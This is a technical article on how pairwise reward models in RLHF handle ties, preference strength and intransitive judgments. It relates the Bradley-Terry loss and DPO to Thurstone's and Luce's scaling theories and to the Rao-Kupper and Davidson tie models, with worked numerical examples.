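# Ties, preference strength and intransitive judgments in reward learning

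## What does a standard pairwise reward model keep, and what does it throw away?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a language model on people's judgments of its output. Developers use it for qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as helpfulness or clarity. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the basic procedure into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preferences between pairs of responses and use them to fit a reward model, which gives a single number to a response to a prompt. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses receive higher numbers.

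Raters often have more to report than which response they prefer. They may find two responses equally good, or one far better than the other. A set of judgments may also form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. The second step discards most of this extra information.

### From judgments to scores

A rater sees a prompt and two responses and marks a preference on a scale. Lambert shows two such scales, a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale without a midpoint. The eight-point scale forces a choice, so a rater without a preference must still pick one response. An LLM judge, a language model that compares responses in place of a human, may also have the option of a tie, as in the prompt for the chat benchmark MT-Bench.

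Whatever interface collects the judgments, the training set usually consists of prompts, each with a chosen response and a rejected response. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes converting both win-loss-tie labels and graded scales to this format. In its early work on its assistant Claude, Anthropic collected grades on an eight-point scale but reduced them to a binary signal for the reward model.

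The link between these records and the scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952 to rank competitors from the results of their matches:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores, d = r_A − r_B is the reward difference, and the logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A difference of 0 gives A a 50% chance of being preferred, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Adding 10 to every score for a prompt changes none of these probabilities, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores for the same prompt.

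Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. In practice it minimises the log-loss, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) = log(1 + e^(−d))

If d is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, the loss is 1.31 at d = −1, 0.69 at d = 0, 0.31 at d = 1 and 0.05 at d = 3. Each update raises the chosen score and lowers the rejected one. The update is large when the model ranks the pair in the wrong order and shrinks as d grows, so its size depends on the model's current scores. The formula has no term for how much better the rater found the chosen response.

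### How the scores shape the language model

In the last step the language model (the "policy", in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning) produces responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts probability towards responses with high scores. Taken too far, this yields text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the reference policy, the model from which training starts. The language model π maximises

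average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over responses y that the trained model gives to prompts x. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows when the trained model favours responses that the reference policy would rarely produce. The constant β controls how strongly training penalises this divergence.

This problem has an exact solution, which Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, take as the common root of many later methods:

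π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) only makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to 1, so it cancels when the formula for response A is divided by the formula for response B. The result is that the odds of producing A rather than B equal the reference policy's odds times e^(d/β). With β = 0.5, a reward difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 7, and a difference of 3 multiplies them by about 400. A reward model that ranks responses correctly but gets the distances between their scores wrong will therefore lead to a different language model.

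Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Solving the equation above for the reward gives r(x,y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x), so the language model's own probabilities define an implicit reward. Both responses in a pair share a prompt, so Z(x) cancels, and the Bradley-Terry loss becomes

loss = −log σ( β log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)] )

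DPO thus uses the same records and the same loss with a different d. It also lacks any information that the chosen-rejected format leaves out.

By late 2026, preference training is one part of a longer process that, in Lambert's account, also includes instruction tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a mathematical answer or a piece of code. Preference training mostly handles style and other qualities that are hard to measure. Several recent recipes train specialist models and then merge them into one. AI feedback costs less than a cent per label, while a human judgment costs a dollar or more. LLM judges now also supply rewards directly by grading responses against a rubric written for the prompt. Companies still regard human preference data as a competitive advantage, though, and the Bradley-Terry model remains the most common kind of reward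 model.

### One batch of labels

Suppose that a batch contains four judgments, invented here for illustration.

| Rater's judgment | What enters the training set | Scores that minimise the loss on it alone |
|---|---|---|
| A is significantly better than B | A chosen, B rejected | r_A above r_B, the further the better |
| C is slightly better than D | C chosen, D rejected | r_C above r_D, the further the better |
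| E and F are equally good | Nothing, or a forced choice between them | Any scores, or one above the other, the further the better |
| G over H, H over I, I over G | Three chosen-rejected pairs | r_G = r_H = r_I |

A standard pairwise reward model gets the same training label whether the annotator judged the preferred response "significantly better" or "slightly better". If the model initially scores the two responses in each pair equally (d = 0), both pairs have a loss of 0.69 and the same gradient with respect to d. Some developers have included the reported strength in the loss, but Lambert finds that no such variant has become standard.

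A tie has no chosen response, so the format has no place for it. If developers drop the pair, training gets no signal that E and F deserve similar scores. If the rater had to choose, the record looks the same as the one for the clear win, and the loss falls as the model scores the arbitrarily chosen response further above the other. Information about ties survives only across many forced choices between equals, where the arbitrary picks should split about evenly and pull the average score difference back towards zero.

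Early preference learning discarded less information about ties. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) had people compare short clips of an agent's behaviour and let them mark two clips as equally good. The method recorded a tie as half a preference in each direction. The loss on that label is smallest at d = 0, so training on a tie pushes the two scores toward each other. The method excluded pairs that people marked as impossible to compare. However, the Bradley-Terry formula has only two outcomes, so even with half-and-half labels it assigns no probability to a tie, unlike the models in a later section.

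The cycle enters the training set intact and runs into a constraint of arithmetic. Around the circle the three reward differences, r_G − r_H, r_H − r_I and r_I − r_G, always add up to zero, so no set of scores can make all three positive. Scores of 1, 0 and −1 for G, H and I satisfy two of the labels, at a total loss of 2.75. Three equal scores satisfy none, but their total loss is only 2.08, the lowest possible. The fitted model then predicts 50% for every pair. Three definite preferences have produced the same scores as three half-and-half ties would. (In a real reward model other data also affect the three scores, so the compromise may settle elsewhere.)

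Many datasets cannot contain a cycle, which requires at least three responses to the same prompt, compared in separate judgments. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI had labellers rank four to nine responses per prompt, then split each ranking into pairs, so the pairs from one ranking could not form a cycle.

### One label per pair

Repeated judgments would carry some information about preference strength. If 100 raters compared A with B and 73 chose A, the best-fitting reward difference would be log(73/27), or about 1. Preference datasets rarely contain such counts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) compares typical reward-modelling data with data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare whole language models. The Arena data covered 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, with over 26,000 per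 model on average. In reward modelling, a response typically appears in only one comparison, so N responses come with N/2 comparisons, while estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N.

A single label is misleading about how strong a preference is, because the loss on that pair keeps falling as the reward difference d grows. The model therefore fits the label best by being certain that the chosen response would be preferred. DPO has the same weakness, and Raheja and Pochhi note that it tends to overfit when preferences in the data are deterministic.

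The method works because a reward model computes each score from the text instead of estimating it separately. Suppose many pairs compare an answer that has a worked example with one that doesn't, and raters choose the worked example 73% of the time. A model that can tell these answers apart only by that feature does best with a reward difference of about 1 for every such pair, even though nobody judged any pair twice. The strength read from d is therefore a choice frequency across pairs that the model treats as alike, and it doesn't depend on how much better a rater thought the chosen answer was.

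Sun and colleagues prove that this kind of generalisation can succeed. If a true reward exists and varies smoothly with the numerical representation of the text, a well-fitted network's predicted probabilities approach the true ones as data accumulate. The guarantee is weak in practice because the error bound shrinks as a power of the number of pairs, with an exponent that falls as the representation gains dimensions. For a reward of smoothness 2 and a representation with 4,096 dimensions, the exponent is below 0.001. The theorem also rules out cycles by assuming that each response has a true score.

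### What accuracy can and cannot detect

Researchers mostly evaluate reward models by accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the model scores the chosen response higher. On older sets of human preferences, disagreement between annotators limited accuracy to 60–70%, which made it hard to tell good models from mediocre ones. Benchmark builders therefore turned to pairs with a checkable reason for the preference.

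RewardBench, by Lambert and colleagues, tests reward models on pairs of responses covering ordinary chat, harder chat with trick questions, safety, and reasoning (for example, correct code against buggy code). A model wins a pair if it scores the chosen response higher by any margin, and guessing earns 50%. Some of the chat pairs use answers already rated from 1 to 10. The easy pairs match an answer rated 10 with one rated 1, and the hard pairs match a 7 or 8 with a 5 or 6. RewardBench uses the rating gap to sort these pairs by difficulty, but a win in either group counts as one win.

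*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reward models can detect small errors and whether style sways them. Each correct and each flawed answer is written in three styles (concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting), and all nine combinations are compared. When the flawed answer had the more elaborate style, even leading models of the time scored only 46.6%, below chance. In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct account of Schrödinger's cat, 4.47 to a copy with one wrong word, and 4.66 to a longer wrong answer. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 0.01 gap between the first two is a preference barely above 50%, yet it counts as fully correct.

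Accuracy by definition depends only on how a reward model orders each pair, not on how far apart the scores are. Cubing every score preserves the order of every pair, so accuracy stays the same on any test set. But scores of 1 and 2 become 1 and 8, and reinforcement learning on the cubed scores would produce a different policy.

Sun and colleagues argue, by contrast, that a reward model needs only to rank responses correctly, because its purpose is to identify the good ones. This is right for best-of-N sampling, where a system generates several responses and returns the one with the highest score, but not for the KL-penalised objective, where d appears in the exponent.

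The distances between rewards also affect how fast training goes. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that reinforcement learning improves the true reward very slowly when reward variance is low, however accurate the reward model is. Reward variance is half the average squared difference in reward between two responses drawn from the language model. A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be a worse teacher than an inaccurate one. This comparison assumes a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each response, but experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with the theory. Those experiments used normalised rewards, so the scale of the scores does not explain the effect. A reward model can also have high variance without having learned preference strength correctly.

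*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) partly tests the distances between rewards. Most of its 1,865 prompts test whether a reward model picks the best of four responses, but 102 form a subset called Ties, made up of questions with many equally correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model scores well on Ties if every correct answer beats every wrong one and the gap between correct and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the correct ones. The reward model with the best overall average, 84.1, scored 81.2 on this subset, while an LLM judge with an average of 80.5 scored 90.6. Ties covers only equality between correct answers, and the benchmark never compares reward differences with preference strengths that raters reported. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which evaluates LLM judges by having them pick the best response, excludes Ties because it does not fit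 that format.

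## What does the difference between two scores measure?

In the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that the higher-scoring response wins. It is less clear what that difference measures about the responses or the people who compared them. Psychologists had already faced the same question. Louis Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) showed how to place handwriting specimens, children's drawings or weights on a scale using only judgments of which of two is better or heavier.

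### Thurstone's law

A person who compares the same two handwriting specimens many times will not always pick the same one. Thurstone proposed that each specimen evokes an impression of quality that varies from one occasion to the next, and that the person picks the specimen with the higher impression at that moment. The more the two ranges of impressions overlap, the more often the choice reverses. The share of comparisons each specimen wins therefore indicates how far apart the typical impressions are, relative to how much the impressions vary.

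Let μ_A and μ_B be the typical impressions of A and B, s_A and s_B their standard deviations (Thurstone's "discriminal dispersions"), and ρ the correlation between the two impressions within one judgment. Then

P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B² − 2ρ·s_A·s_B) )

Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point z standard deviations above its mean. Thurstone used the formula in reverse. He looked up the z that matched the observed proportion and multiplied it by the square root to get the distance μ_A − μ_B.

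Thurstone called the psychological scale "at best an artificial construct" and defined it as the spacing that makes one observer's impressions normally distributed, so for a single observer normality holds by definition. When each judge in a group compares a pair once, normality becomes an assumption. He considered it safe unless prejudices for or against particular features split the group. Preference datasets for language models pool many raters, so this caveat applies to them.

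The full formula has more unknowns than data, because every pair of items brings its own correlation. Thurstone therefore described five cases with increasingly strong assumptions. In the last, Case V, all dispersions equal one value s and the impressions are uncorrelated, which leaves

P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / (s√2) )

Thurstone recommended Case V only for coarse scaling and expected Case IV, which lets the dispersions vary a little, to be the most useful. The assumption of zero correlation matters less than it seems. A generous mood may make a rater think better of both specimens, but the shared shift cancels when the rater compares them. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) proves that any correlation gives the same predictions as zero, as long as it is the same for every pair.

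### Adding up distances

Suppose A beats B 69% of the time and B beats C 69% of the time. If the unit is the standard deviation of the difference between two impressions, each gap is 0.5 under Case V, because Φ(0.5) is about 0.69. The gap between A and C is then 1, and since Φ(1) is about 0.84, A has about an 84% chance of beating C.

The logistic model makes nearly the same prediction. A 69% win rate corresponds to a difference of log(69/31), or 0.80, two such steps make 1.60, and σ(1.60) is about 83%. The curves separate only over long distances:

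| Steps apart, each step a 69% win | Normal model | Logistic model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 69% |
| 2 | 84% | 83% |
| 4 | 98% | 96% |
| 6 | 99.9% | 99.2% |

At six steps, the normal model predicts an upset about once in 700 comparisons and the logistic model about once in 125. Few datasets can distinguish these rates. Yellott describes a third model, the zoologist Dawkins's 1969 threshold model, which would predict an 81% chance that A is chosen over C, and notes that all three models fitted Dawkins's own choice data very well.

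All these models share the assumption that distances add up, and data can contradict it. If A beat C only 60% of the time, no three positions on a line would reproduce the three win rates. Mosteller (1951), in *Remarks on the method of paired comparisons*, turned this into a statistical test for Case V. The procedure fits scores to all the observed win rates, computes from those scores the rate that each pair should show, and measures how far the observed rates depart from the fitted ones. Win rates near 50% fluctuate more by chance than rates near 100%, so Mosteller first converts each rate p to an angle θ = arcsin √p, whose variance in squared degrees is about 821/n whatever the value of p. With n comparisons per pair and k items, the statistic is

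χ² = Σ (θ_fitted − θ_observed)² / (821/n), with (k − 1)(k − 2)/2 degrees of freedom

Two items leave no degrees of freedom, because a single gap can match any win rate. Three items leave one.

Mosteller's example was the 1948 season of baseball's American League, in which each of the eight teams played about 22 games against every other team. The statistic came to 14.78 on 21 degrees of freedom, and chance alone would produce a larger value more than 80% of the time. Other seasons fitted even better than chance should allow. One suggested reason was that the totals mix home and away games. A team that wins 75% of one kind and 25% of the other wins half overall, but its win total varies less than the number of heads from a fair coin.

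A good fit can be weak evidence for the model, though. For three closely matched items with 48 comparisons per pair, Mosteller calculated that an error of 12.5 percentage points in one pair's win rate raises the chance of rejecting the model only from 5% to 16%. A bad fit is ambiguous because it can come from unequal dispersions or from items that differ along more than one dimension. In some games, the second problem is so severe that no single scale works.

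Most pairs in typical preference data have only one label, so the data cannot show, pair by pair, whether the distances between scores add up. Training returns scores either way. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that minimising the Bradley-Terry loss finds the scores whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the true ones in average KL divergence, with more weight on pairs that appear more often. When the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, the distances therefore depend partly on which pairs the developers compared.

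### Luce's choice axiom

In 1959, the psychologist Duncan Luce derived the logistic scale without assuming that impressions fluctuate. His choice axiom restricts only the observable probabilities. The chance of choosing A from a subset must equal A's chance in the full set divided by the total chance, also in the full set, of the options in that subset. Removing an option therefore leaves the odds between the others unchanged. If people choose tea twice as often as milk when coffee is available, they must also do so when it isn't.

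It follows that every option has a positive number v, and that

P(A chosen from a set) = v_A / (sum of v over the set)

For two options, the probability of choosing A is v_A/(v_A + v_B), which becomes the Bradley-Terry formula when v = e^r. Odds multiply along a chain. In the example above, the odds that A is preferred to C are (69/31)², or about 5 to 1, which again gives a probability of 83%.

The two routes lead to the same model if Thurstone's impressions follow a double exponential (Gumbel) distribution instead of a normal one, because the difference between two such impressions is logistic. Yellott shows that other distributions also give this model for pairs, but only the double exponential also satisfies Luce's axiom for choices among three options. Pairwise data therefore cannot show how the impressions behind the choices fluctuate, or whether they fluctuate at all, and even a perfect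 fit to a Bradley-Terry model is no evidence that raters have an internal quantity of satisfaction.

Yellott also found a weaker condition that implies the same distribution. If someone chooses one drink from k identical cups of coffee, k identical cups of tea and k identical glasses of milk, the chance of choosing coffee should presumably not depend on k. Among models with independent fluctuations of the same shape for every item, only the double exponential guarantees this. If impressions were normally distributed, the favourite drink would be chosen more often as k increased, because the best of many draws varies less than a single draw.

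### Reliable choices and strong feelings

All of these scales are based on how consistently people choose, not how much they care about the result. Thurstone recognized the difference, writing in *Psychophysical Analysis* that the psychological continuum "does not necessarily have either magnitude or intensity". In *A Mental Unit of Measurement*, he called it out of date to read such a scale as the intensity of a sensation.

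If two copies of a helpful answer differ only by a misspelled word in the first line, perhaps 99 raters in 100 will choose the clean copy, although few would mind getting the other. The best-fitting reward difference is log 99, or about 4.6. Suppose raters also compare two treatment plans for a serious illness, one with a better chance of a cure and the other with milder side effects. If they split 60 to 40, the reward difference is about 0.4, even if many on both sides feel strongly. In the KL-penalised objective with β = 0.5, the first difference multiplies the odds of producing the preferred response by about 9,800 and the second by 2.25, so the language model learns to avoid the typo much more strongly than the less popular treatment plan.

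Thurstone's full formula can account for the typo. Near-identical answers evoke near-identical impressions, so ρ is close to 1 and the denominator is close to 0. With dispersions of 1 and ρ = 0.999, a gap of 0.1 gives a 99% win rate. Case V assumes ρ = 0 for every pair, so it would wrongly infer a gap of about 3.2 from the same win rate.

Economists have measured this effect with options whose value is known. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, propose that a comparison is easier when the difference in value is large relative to the total difference between the options' features. Their phone plan example is useful to work through with numbers.

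Plan Y costs $10.95 a month plus $4.45 per gigabyte, plan X costs $11 plus $3.45, and plan Z costs $32 plus $1.60. A customer who uses 11.35 gigabytes a month saves $11.30 by choosing either X or Z over Y. The customer can easily see that X beats Y, because X costs five cents more in fees and a dollar less per gigabyte. Seeing that Z beats Y is harder, because it means weighing a fee about $21 higher against much cheaper data. The ratio of value difference to feature difference is 0.99 for X and 0.21 for Z. A plan identical to Y but one cent cheaper has a ratio of 1, the highest possible, so the theory treats a one-cent advantage as being as easy to see as any advantage can be.

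In experiments with goods of this kind, Shubatt and Yang found that people chose the less valuable option more than four times as often when the ratio was lowest as when it was highest. Smaller differences in value account for part of that contrast, since the ratio contains both quantities. Still, a scale built from choice frequencies would place X further from Y than Z, although the customer saves the same amount.

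The way developers build a dataset can make score differences an even less accurate measure of how readers feel. Pukdee and colleagues show that if the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt come independently from two separate sources, the Bradley-Terry model fits exactly, and a response's score is the logarithm of the probability that the first source produces it divided by the probability that the second does. Suppose a strong model writes every chosen response and a weak model writes every rejected one, and a stock closing line appears in 90% of the chosen responses and 1% of the rejected ones, regardless of the rest of the text. Adding that line to a response then raises its score by 6.8, even if no reader cares about it.

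Large differences in quality are often easy to notice, so reliability and importance frequently rise together. Reliability is the right thing to measure for predicting which response people will pick, but problems arise when developers read d as the size of a benefit. Labels such as "slightly better" provide separate information, which a model can use by placing cut-offs along d.

### Responses that are harder to judge

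Case V also assumes that all items are equally easy to judge. Thurstone (1927), in *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, gives an example where they are not. Judges agree closely about specimen A, less about B and least about C, and the dispersion of their judgments grows by a factor of 1.5 from each specimen to the next. B lies above A by the dispersion of A, and C lies above B by the dispersion of B. The judges then prefer B to A and C to B equally often, 71% of the time, even though the gap between B and C is 1.5 times the gap between A and B.

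A test of additivity barely detects the error. Under the true model, C beats A in 84.5% of comparisons, while Case V, fitted to the two 71% rates, predicts 86.6%. Distinguishing these rates would take over a thousand comparisons of A and C. A scale can therefore pass Mosteller's test comfortably and still have one gap wrong by half. If only one item has an unusual dispersion, Case V misplaces only that item, as Mosteller showed in an earlier part of the same series.

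Estimating a separate dispersion for each item requires more data. With n items, the model has 2n − 2 free quantities to estimate from n(n − 1)/2 win rates, so it needs at least four items, and testing the fit requires five. Two responses per prompt are too few, so a reward model would have to learn from the text which kinds of response divide raters.

Dispersion also affects choices among more than two options. *Leading the field* (2014) considers items with the same mean and different variances. In any pair, each item wins half the time, but among three or more, the most variable item wins most often because it produces the most extreme impressions. By symmetry, it also comes last most often. Equal scores in pairwise data therefore don't guarantee equal chances of being picked as the best of four.

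*Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) also allows for the divided groups that worried Thurstone. It includes a version of the normal model in which both means and variances depend on a type, so different groups can have different scales.

### Thurstonian scales for language models

Researchers now apply Thurstone's method to language models' own choices. *Utility Engineering* (2025) represents the utility of each outcome as a normal distribution, and fits each distribution's mean and variance to a model's choices between pairs of outcomes. It treats the quality of the fit as a measure of how coherent the preferences are, and reports that larger models have more complete and more transitive preferences. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) extends the approach to forced choices about educational values.

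A large gap between two fitted mean utilities shows that the model chooses consistently between the two options, relative to the fitted variances. The word "utility" can suggest intensity, but as with the handwriting scale, the gap doesn't show that the model "cares" more about that choice than about another.

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses the scale within this limit. It fixes every variance at 1 and fits means for 500 concepts from 12,500 comparisons. Those comparisons cover at most about a tenth of the 124,750 possible pairs, so predictions for the rest depend on additivity. From the fitted means, the paper computes "decisiveness", an explicit measure of consistency. It is the average distance of the predicted choice probabilities from 50%, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

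Researchers can also calculate a language model's choice probabilities from the scores it gives to the possible answer tokens, without asking the same question many times. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) proposes checking these probabilities by using two answer labels for the same alternative. Each label should receive half the probability. If not, a preference for a label or a position has affected the scale.

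Reward models can also learn distributions. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) has a language model assign probabilities to a finite set of ratings for each response. The chance that A beats B is the chance that a rating drawn for A exceeds one drawn for B. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which every response has a Gumbel distribution of the same fixed shape. When the shape is learned instead, the distribution can be wide for a response that is hard to judge, or have two peaks for one that divides raters.

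The paper reports accuracy gains of 2.9% to 7.4% over earlier reward models, but its comparisons don't isolate the benefit of learning distributions. Its 32-billion-parameter version averages 68.5 on three benchmarks, against 64.3 for a 27-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model built on a different language model. The Bradley-Terry model did better on two of the three, and the paper's model has the higher average only because it scored 75.6 on the third, against 57.9. Training on single binary labels also pushes the chosen response towards the top rating and the rejected one towards the bottom, so the learned spread may not match how much raters disagree. The method needs extra labels that mark responses as good, normal or bad to tie the ratings to absolute quality.

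When ratings are discrete, two responses can receive the same rating, which the formula counts as a win for neither. The probabilities that A beats B and that B beats A therefore add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability of equal ratings.

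## How can a model give a tie its own probability?

That leftover probability depends on how many ratings the scale offers, so it is more a by-product of the scale than an account of when raters call a tie. Statisticians have modelled ties directly since about 1960. Before then, according to *Some aspects of paired-comparison experiments* (1959), some methods didn't let judges declare a tie, while others ignored ties or divided them between the two items, equally or at random. Developers of language models still take these shortcuts. For example, the developers of Llama 3 discarded pairs of similar responses before DPO training, as Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*. With a model that predicts how often ties occur, researchers can also calculate how each shortcut affects the learned reward difference.

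### A threshold on Thurstone's scale

Thurstone's rater always picks the item with the higher momentary impression, however small the gap. Glenn and David (1960) assumed instead that a rater cannot perceive a gap smaller than some threshold τ, and calls a tie whenever the gap falls between −τ and τ. Let m be the distance between the typical impressions of A and B, measured in standard deviations of the difference between two impressions. The gap on a single occasion then follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation 1, which gives

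P(A preferred) = Φ(m − τ)

P(B preferred) = Φ(−m − τ)

P(tie) = Φ(m + τ) − Φ(m − τ)

When the threshold τ is 0, ties have zero probability and the model reduces to Thurstone's. Two equal items tie with probability 2Φ(τ) − 1, so they tie about half the time when τ = 0.67.

*A Comparison of Two Scaling Procedures in Paired-Comparison Experiments Involving Ties* (Wong, 1960) shows how to estimate both the threshold τ and the distance m from data, by adding the ties to each side's wins in turn. The chance that A wins or ties is Φ(τ + m), and the chance that B wins or ties is Φ(τ − m). *Drawn Games and Tied Pools* (Edwards, 2025) gives a chess example in which A wins 32 of 72 games, B wins 8, and 32 are ties. A wins or ties in 89% of the games and B in 56%, which correspond to z-values of 1.22 and 0.14. Half the sum of these values is τ, 0.68, and half their difference is m, 0.54.

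The two estimates are correlated, so Glenn and David proposed replacing the normal curve with one based on the arcsine, which removes the correlation in large samples. Wong compared the two curves on twelve colour-scaling experiments and four tests of food products. The normal curve fitted slightly better in most cases, but the difference was small. But in seven of the sixteen experiments, both versions failed a goodness-of-fit test at the 10% level, when chance alone would produce one or two failures. The model was often wrong in some way, although the test doesn't show how.

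### The same threshold on the logistic scale

Rao and Kupper (1967) applied the same idea to the Bradley-Terry model. The difference between two impressions now follows a logistic distribution centred on d, and the rater names a winner only if that difference exceeds a threshold α. Writing θ for e^α, a number of at least 1, the three probabilities are

P(A preferred) = σ(d − α) = e^d / (e^d + θ)

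P(B preferred) = σ(−d − α) = 1 / (1 + θe^d)

P(tie) = σ(d + α) − σ(d − α) = (θ² − 1) · P(A preferred) · P(B preferred)

Two equal responses tie with probability (θ − 1)/(θ + 1). A has an even chance of winning outright when its reward exceeds B's by the threshold. Setting θ = 1 gives the Bradley-Terry model.

Chen and colleagues assume, rather than estimate, that equal responses tie half the time, which gives θ = 3 and a threshold of log 3, or about 1.10. For d = 1, A wins with probability 2.718/5.718 = 0.475 and B wins with probability 1/9.155 = 0.109, leaving a 0.415 probability of a tie.

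Without the threshold, A would win 73% of the time and B 27%, so the threshold turns 35% of A's wins and 59% of B's into ties. B loses a larger share because when the lower-scoring response makes the better impression, it usually does so narrowly, and the threshold turns narrow wins into ties.

A reward model can train on these formulas directly, using the negative log probability of the rater's reported outcome as its loss. For a win, the loss is −log σ(d − α), which is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss with a margin of α. For a tie, it is −log P(tie), which is lowest at d = 0.

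### A tie probability without a threshold

Davidson (1970) started from the odds of winning, with no assumption about perception. Luce's choice axiom requires the odds of A over B to stay at e^d when a third outcome becomes available. The Rao-Kupper model breaks this rule, since at d = 1 its odds are 0.475 to 0.109, or 4.35, instead of 2.72. Davidson kept the rule and added a second one, that the probability of a tie should be proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities:

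P(A preferred) / P(B preferred) = e^d

P(tie) = c · √( P(A preferred) · P(B preferred) )

These two conditions determine everything else. If B wins with probability p, then A wins with probability e^d · p, and the tie has probability c · e^(d/2) · p. The three must add up to 1, which fixes p. Dividing through by e^(d/2) gives a symmetrical form:

P(A preferred) = e^(d/2) / S

P(B preferred) = e^(−d/2) / S

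P(tie) = c / S, where S = e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + c

The constant c sets how common ties are. Two equal items tie with probability c/(2 + c), and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry when c = 0 (Firth, Kosmidis and Turner, 2019, *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*).

The notation for this constant varies between papers. Edwards uses c itself as the parameter, as do Firth and colleagues, whereas Chen and colleagues write c as 2ν and report ν. With a Davidson parameter of 1, equal responses therefore tie half the time in Chen and colleagues' notation and a third of the time in the notation that uses c.

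With the factor of 2 and a parameter of 1 (so c = 2), S at d = 1 is 1.649 + 0.607 + 2 = 4.255. The probabilities are 0.387 that A wins, 0.143 that B wins, and 0.470 that they tie. Without the factor of 2, the same parameter value would give probabilities of 0.51, 0.19 and 0.31, respectively.

| Reward difference d | Rao-Kupper, θ = 3: win, tie, loss | Davidson, c = 2: win, tie, loss |
|---|---|---|
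| 0 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.48, 0.42, 0.11 | 0.39, 0.47, 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.71, 0.25, 0.04 | 0.53, 0.39, 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.95, 0.05, 0.01 | 0.78, 0.21, 0.01 |

The probability of a tie falls much more slowly with the difference d under Davidson's model, roughly as e^(−d/2) at large d, compared with e^(−d) under Rao-Kupper. A tie label is therefore weaker evidence under Davidson's model that d is small. At d = 1, the tie loss pushes d towards zero with a gradient of magnitude 0.37 under Rao-Kupper and 0.12 under Davidson.

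### What the shortcuts do to a difference of 1

Suppose that raters do produce ties, and that a developer fits an ordinary Bradley-Terry model anyway. With unlimited data on pairs of this kind, the learned difference is the logarithm of the odds that A is the chosen response in the training set. Breaking ties by coin flip adds half the tie probability to each side. Dropping ties leaves only the two win probabilities. For a true difference of 1 under Rao-Kupper with θ = 3:

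coin flips: log( (0.475 + 0.208) / (0.109 + 0.208) ) = log(0.683 / 0.317) = 0.77

dropped ties: log(0.475 / 0.109) = 1.47

And under Davidson with c = 2:

coin flips: log( (0.387 + 0.235) / (0.143 + 0.235) ) = log(0.622 / 0.378) = 0.50

dropped ties: log(0.387 / 0.143) = 1.00

| True model, with d = 1 | Ties broken by coin flip | Ties dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Rao-Kupper, θ = 3 | 0.77 | 1.47 |
| Davidson, c = 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

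Whether dropping ties does more harm than breaking them by coin flip depends on which model describes the raters. With β = 0.5 in the KL-penalised objective, the true difference multiplies the odds of producing A by 7.4. Under Davidson's model, dropping ties is the better choice, because the learned difference also multiplies the odds by 7.4, compared with 2.7 for coin flips. Under Rao-Kupper, dropping ties does more damage, multiplying the odds by 19, compared with 4.6 for coin flips.

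The Rao-Kupper errors arise because ties hide narrow wins. A made the slightly better impression in about 62% of the ties at d = 1, and B did in the other 38%. Breaking ties by coin flip replaces this split with an even one, which makes A look worse than it is. Dropping ties removes a larger share of B's wins than of A's, which makes A look better than it is.

Both errors depend on the rate t at which equal responses tie. For small differences under Rao-Kupper, breaking ties by coin flip multiplies d by 1 − t², and dropping ties multiplies it by 1 + t. At t = 0.5, these factors are 0.75 and 1.5. At t = 0.1, coin flips shrink the difference by 1%, while dropping ties inflates it by 10%. Under Davidson, the factors are 1 − t for coin flips and exactly 1 for dropping ties.

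A half-and-half label, as in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, has the same average effect as a coin flip, so it shrinks differences in the same way. *Extended Bradley-Terry models* (2010) describes half a win for each side as a "crude alternative" to a proper tie model. The Elo system for rating chess players uses this rule for draws, but Szczecinski and Djebbi (2019) showed in *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* that its updates are exactly those of Davidson's model with c = 2, on a scale where every difference is half as large.

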